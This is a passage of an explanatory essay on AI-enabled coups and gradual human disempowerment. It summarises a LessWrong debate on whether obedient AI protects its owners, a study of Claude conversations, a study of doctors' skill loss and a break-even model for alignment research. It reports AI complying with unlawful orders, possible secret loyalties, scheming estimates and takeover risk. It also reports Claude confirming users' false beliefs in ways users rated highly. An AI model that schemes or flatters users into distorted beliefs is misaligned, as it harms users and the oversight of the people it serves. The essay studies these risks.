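This could matter to a ruler whose order needs five subordinates to carry it out. If each decided independently at the rates from the die task, five people would all comply about 1% of the time, and five machines about 70% of the time. In reality, subordinates influence each other, and five copies of the same model would tend to comply or refuse together. Every copy would share any secret loyalty, but also any well-trained refusal.

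We shouldn't treat these percentages as estimates for an army, because lying about a die roll for a little money is very different from firing on a crowd. The participants also risked little by refusing, whereas a soldier may go to prison, so soldiers may obey far more often than they did. Developers have retrained their models many times since, and a newer model could be more or less willing to cheat. The gap between people and machines is probably more informative than either figure alone, but we don't know whether it would be as wide for orders to use force.

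### How this differs from gradual disempowerment

If a few people seize power with loyal AI, most citizens lose their influence, as they do in gradual disempowerment. But in a coup, someone such as a president or company executive wants power and gets it by using AI systems that do what that person intends. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to want the outcome, and even the leaders of rival companies and parties might eventually lose the ability to change course.

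The remedies also differ. Giving many independent bodies access to advanced AI makes a coup harder, but it does little to reduce the competition that pushes each body to replace its staff with AI, and could intensify it. AI that refuses unlawful orders would obstruct a coup, but a government could gradually stop caring what its citizens think without ever issuing an unlawful order.

Both dangers grow when a state stops depending on its citizens. Gradual disempowerment could also make a coup easier by removing the officials and soldiers who might have refused to take part. Mass surveillance, the use that Anthropic rejected on principle, would mainly help a government that already wanted to control its people. But reliable autonomous weapons could weaken the public's influence over a government even if it wanted only to keep its own soldiers out of danger.

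## Whether people with obedient AI can keep their influence

People might lose their influence through gradual disempowerment even if each of them owns an AI that does exactly what they ask. Critics of the 2025 disempowerment paper think such an AI would be enough to protect its owner. If they are right, people could delegate to AI without losing their influence, and progress on alignment would make delegation safer.

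The critics debated this with the paper's authors on the forum LessWrong, mostly in the comments under the paper's announcement. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, posted the best-known objection. He admitted he hadn't read the paper in detail, and he later downvoted his own comment after someone complained about how much approval it was getting. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, defended him for raising "an obvious objection that we didn't directly address".

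### What the critics expect aligned AI to do

Greenblatt's objection assumes that developers solve single-single alignment (the forum's term for getting one AI to do what one person or organisation wants) at little cost. People own almost everything today, and each owner could have an AI look after their interests. If another actor found a way to gain influence, the owner's AI could copy it. People would then keep roughly their initial share of wealth and influence, even if they never cooperated. Greenblatt took this idea, known as the strategy-stealing assumption, from Christiano.

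He also expected people to ask their AI for advice. If it told them that a new way of running a company or government would end in total human disempowerment, they would choose something else. They wouldn't need to be public-spirited to do so, because shareholders, board members and officials all want to keep their own power. He didn't believe very powerful people would put off asking until their own organisations had already deluded them.

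Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, made a similar case in more detail. He assumed that developers can stop AI systems from telling serious lies or tampering with measurements, and that AI "police" would catch most of the exceptions. He also assumed that nobody gives AI systems strong property rights before they are known to be aligned, and that there is no world war that could destroy humanity. Under those conditions, owners would know what their AI was doing and could use it for something else. Politicians could see when a system had terrible results and replace it.

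Roger wasn't sure the first condition would hold. He put the chance that AI capable of replacing people would scheme against its developers at perhaps 20%, and added perhaps another 10% for serious lying without scheming. But he couldn't see how disempowerment would happen if all three conditions held. He asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win by pointing out that people were starving while the machines built monuments. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* cites both Roger and Greenblatt for the view that disempowerment is a problem but not an existential threat by itself.

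Greenblatt expects some humans to keep most of the power, but he accepts that the distribution among them could be extremely unequal. He also thought it plausible that conflict during a very rapid technological transition would kill more than half of humanity, even with aligned AI. People without property or a vote that counts could therefore lose all influence in a future he wouldn't call human disempowerment. Part of the dispute is whether the danger is that no humans control AI or that only a few do.

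### Competition between obedient AIs

One of the paper's authors replied to Roger that much of the harm wouldn't involve lies. Many shareholders already have little idea what their companies do. And if a chief executive finds that the firm is doing something harmful because all its rivals do it, shutting down one department won't stop the harm. This author was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it could make an AI takeover more likely. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also counts this connection among the paper's strengths.

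Duvenaud accepted that AI aligned with one person might find that person a way out of a destructive competition, but he doubted it would. He said his view depended on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. If several local governments were in an arms race and each had an AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it. Or each might try to commit to threats before the others do, while governments with weaker AI refuse any deal for fear that its complicated terms will ruin them later.

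He also imagined monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some have human representatives who sincerely work for them, but these representatives can't always make money as freely as people in the city who care only about their own growth. The price of forest land keeps rising until even monkeys with investments have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent, even though no representative has betrayed them. Duvenaud said the analogy was complicated and invited people to point out where it fails. The obvious objection involves the strategy-stealing assumption, since a representative who could invest as well as anyone else might keep the monkeys' share of the city's wealth intact.

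In June 2025, his co-author Jan Kulveit replied in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerment*. He asked whether companies and states would get AI representatives too. If they do, their AI systems can share information and follow a single plan, while individuals' systems serve millions of people who want different things. Kulveit illustrated this with a world in which individuals have 60% of the influence, companies 20% and states 20%. If AI then doubled what individuals could do but tripled what companies and states could do (both figures are invented), the individuals' share would fall to 50%.

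Greenblatt could reply that people own the companies. Against this, Duvenaud pointed out in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly failed to share in the new wealth. Kings once owned nearly everything and later became figureheads. A commenter on LessWrong objected that kings gave up their powers peacefully only after other kings had been beheaded, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

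Duvenaud isn't certain that owners would lose. He told Wiblin that people might go on collecting a small share of the wealth forever, and that life might be comfortable for a long time as almost everything gets cheaper. He expects the danger to come later, when the machine economy has grown enough to compete with people for land or energy. Greenblatt noted that feeding everyone costs about 1% of world output today, and another participant answered that living as comfortably as people do now costs something like all of it. But if the economy grew a hundredfold, keeping everyone at today's standard of living would take only about 1% of output. Whether people got that 1% would depend on whether anyone with power still respected their claim to it.

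### Who pays for staying in charge

David Krueger, who co-wrote the disempowerment paper and, with Critch, the longer paper that preceded the 2020 dispute, offered Greenblatt a simple model. Two teams of people and AI systems compete, and whichever is stronger at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B tells its AI the same, but adds that its people must stay in charge. Krueger predicts that Team A will survive but its people will no longer be in power.

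Greenblatt replied that this depends on how large a disadvantage it is to stay in charge. If alignment is solved, B's AI can pursue power just as A's does and still defer to B's people about what to do with the results, so B has almost a 50% chance of winning. He then considered a case where alignment isn't solved, B has to spend an extra month on it, and that work succeeds half the time. If B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, it is more than a month ahead in a third of cases, so it wins with an aligned AI in a sixth of all cases.

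These numbers support Christiano's 2020 case for reducing what people give up to use aligned AI, since doing so raises team B's chance from about 17% to nearly 50%. But this doesn't help people who, like team A, choose not to stay in charge.

Greenblatt thought the main disagreement with Krueger was whether a careful team loses resources once or continually. Suppose two teams start with equal resources. If the careful one loses a tenth of its resources once and then grows as fast as its rival, it keeps 47% of the total indefinitely. If it instead grows by 8% a year while its rival grows by 10%, it has 29% after 50 years and about 2% after 200. Krueger expected the loss to continue even with perfectly aligned AI, because a responsible team would still have to verify that its AI was aligned, while a reckless team would use its AI without checking.

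Krueger also argued that an obedient AI may help its user take a bad risk. The AI could truthfully report that it can build a successor that will win the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. He thought people would tell it to go ahead. If they took ten such gambles, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 35%. Greenblatt would probably classify the result as a failure of alignment, not as gradual disempowerment. Under either label, competition can lead people who have an aligned AI to build a misaligned one.

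John Wentworth was more optimistic about a stronger kind of obedience. He thought that if researchers could build AI that works as an extension of its user, like a prosthetic leg, it would address disempowerment quite directly. He described this as a research direction, still far from a technical plan. Duvenaud confirmed that he and his coauthors disagreed. They thought even fully aligned personal AI wouldn't necessarily solve collective problems in people's favour.

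Duvenaud thinks governments are unlikely to let citizens have AI powerful enough to organise a coup or an effective protest. If so, a citizen's AI couldn't copy whatever the state's AI does, and strategy-stealing would fail even with perfect alignment.

### Whether people would take good advice

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubted that people who lack wisdom would get it from an AI that serves their preferences. He pointed out that Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela. Chávez either didn't ask or didn't listen, and Byrnes saw no reason an AI adviser would have changed that. People who want to believe something can use an AI to find better arguments for it, or they can avoid the subject.

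A developer could train the AI to give more weight to what its user would want after careful thought. Byrnes saw a problem with this too, because an AI that makes people wiser than they asked to be is steering them, which undermines the reason for wanting an obedient AI. Kulveit went further and called the idea of an AI that is both wise and aligned with a single person incoherent. He imagined such an AI telling its user that the government needed massive reform, then explaining that it couldn't legally help with that and offering mental health advice instead.

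Another participant thought humanity would lose only some of its influence this way, because the people who listened to their AI would keep theirs. Byrnes answered that a few good decisions can't solve a problem that requires everyone to cooperate. For example, a race would continue if half of the decision-makers let their AI negotiate a treaty to end it and the rest refused to take part.

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, provides some evidence about how people already use AI advice. Douglas and Duvenaud also co-wrote the disempowerment paper. The study used automated classifiers to look through about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, their value judgments or their actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's unfounded belief that others are persecuting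 them, declare who is in the wrong in a relationship, or write a complete message for the user to send to a partner.

Severe cases were rare.

| What the conversation could distort | How often the potential was severe |
|---|---|
| beliefs about reality | about 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| value judgments | about 1 in 2,100 |
| actions | about 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 cases of the kind in the first row each day, so even a rare problem would affect many people.

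Users gave potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs-up more often than other conversations. Approval fell below the usual level when there were signs that someone had acted on Claude's judgment or sent a message it had written. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated the conversations highly. The share of rated conversations that were potentially disempowering also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the study couldn't establish why.

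The ratings support Byrnes, because they suggest that people don't reliably recognise advice that leaves them worse at judging for themselves. They are also a problem for any training method that rewards what users like. In many of these conversations Claude did what the user asked, so better intent alignment in the narrow sense wouldn't necessarily help. An AI that aimed at its user's considered interests might push back on, for example, a request to write a message for them.

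The study is limited as evidence about a whole society. A single conversation rarely shows what someone did afterwards, so the rates mostly measure the potential for harm. The users who rate conversations may be unusual, and all of them were using one company's product. Critics can also point out that the study found no severe cases in the great majority of conversations. The study tests only the critics' assumption that people will use an honest adviser well, and doesn't show that people are losing influence over companies or governments.

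### Doctors who worked with AI

People can take back the work they delegate only if they are also still able to do it. According to a transcript published by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, Duvenaud expects investors to lose interest in human skill and ask why they should fund universities when full automation offers better returns. He is predicting the distant future, but a 2025 medical study suggests that experienced professionals may lose some skill within months.

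In a study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths during the examination. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

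In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, the centres used AI on some dates and not on others, and doctors working without it found an adenoma in 145 of 648 examinations (22.4%). The difference is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

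AI may not have caused the whole drop. The study was observational, and the patients were different before and after AI was introduced. The centres also performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first period, possibly because the later patients had fewer growths to find. If so, a loss of skill would explain only part of the 6-point drop.

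The study also didn't test whether the doctors recovered their skill after a period without AI, which is the question that matters most to the argument about disempowerment. Delegation is easy to reverse if a few weeks of practice would restore the skill, but reversing it may take a generation if hospitals stop training people to work unaided. Greenblatt and Roger could add that people don't need to match an AI's skill to control it, just as a patient can change doctors without knowing how to perform a colonoscopy. People would still need a trustworthy way to tell when something had gone wrong, and the critics expect other aligned AI systems to provide that.

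### A break-even comparison

So the evidence leaves the chance of structural loss very uncertain. An invented example shows how much that matters to the value of alignment research. Deployment here means that companies and governments hand over most economic and political functions to AI. Its probability is *d*₀ without further progress on alignment and *d*₁ with it. After deployment, misaligned AI causes a catastrophe with probability *m*₀ without that progress and *m*₁ with it, and people permanently lose their influence to obedient AI with probability *s* either way.

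To keep things simple, the two disasters are equally bad and can't both happen, and a world without deployment is safe. The chance of disaster is then

- without progress: *d*₀(*m*₀ + *s*)
- with progress: *d*₁(*m*₁ + *s*).

Progress does net harm only if the second is larger, which means that

*d*₀ < *d*₁(*m*₁ + *s*) / (*m*₀ + *s*).

Suppose that progress raises the chance of deployment to 95% and cuts the chance of a misalignment catastrophe from 20% to 5%. If *s* is 10%, progress does net harm only if *d*₀, the chance of deployment without that progress, is below 47.5%. Progress lowers the total chance of disaster from 27% to about 14% if *d*₀ is 90%, but raises it from 12% to about 14% if *d*₀ is 40%.

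With *s* at 0.4, the break-even point rises to about 0.71. Someone who thinks alignment research does net harm must therefore believe that a lack of progress would cut the chance of deployment by at least half if structural loss is unlikely, or by at least a quarter if it is fairly likely. A high *s* isn't enough by itself to justify that view. Because *m*₀ and *s* together can't exceed 1, *s* can be at most 0.8 with these values, which raises the break-even point to only 0.81.

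Defenders of the research who think AI will be deployed almost regardless of how well aligned it is can therefore accept that disempowerment is likely. Those who think structural loss is unlikely, as Greenblatt does, can accept that poor alignment would often prevent deployment. The research is harder to defend for those who also think misalignment was never very dangerous. If *m*₀ is 0.1 instead of 0.2 and *s* is 0.4, progress does net harm whenever *d*₀ is below about 0.86.

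Much of the LessWrong debate is about whether progress would change *s*. Greenblatt and Roger think that aligned AI would help people notice and prevent structural loss, so progress would lower *s*. Critch's worry about treaties implies that earlier deployment would raise *s*. If *s*₀ is the chance of structural loss without progress and *s*₁ the chance with it, the break-even point becomes *d*₁(*m*₁ + *s*₁) / (*m*₀ + *s*₀).

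| Effect of alignment progress on structural loss | *s*₀ | *s*₁ | Progress does net harm if *d*₀ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, and the loss is unlikely | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.475 |
| none, and the loss is fairly likely | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.71 |
| aligned AI helps people prevent it | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| earlier deployment leaves less time to prevent it | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.87 |

If progress raised *s* by more than 0.15, the amount it lowers the risk of misalignment here, it would do net harm even if it made deployment no more likely. This may describe the worry better than the original version does, since Critch wrote about when AI arrives, not whether it does. Someone who puts *d*₀ at 0.9 and *s*₀ at 0.4 would have reason to oppose the research only if they thought earlier deployment raised the chance of structural loss to about 0.52.

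The comparison leaves out the benefits of AI, such as better medicine, and counting them would favour whatever makes a good deployment more likely. The comparison also gives both disasters the same weight. Structural loss might be less bad than a sudden catastrophe because of the long period of comfort Duvenaud describes before people lose out. If structural loss were half as bad, an *s* of 0.4 would count as 0.2, and the break-even point would fall from 0.71 to 0.59.
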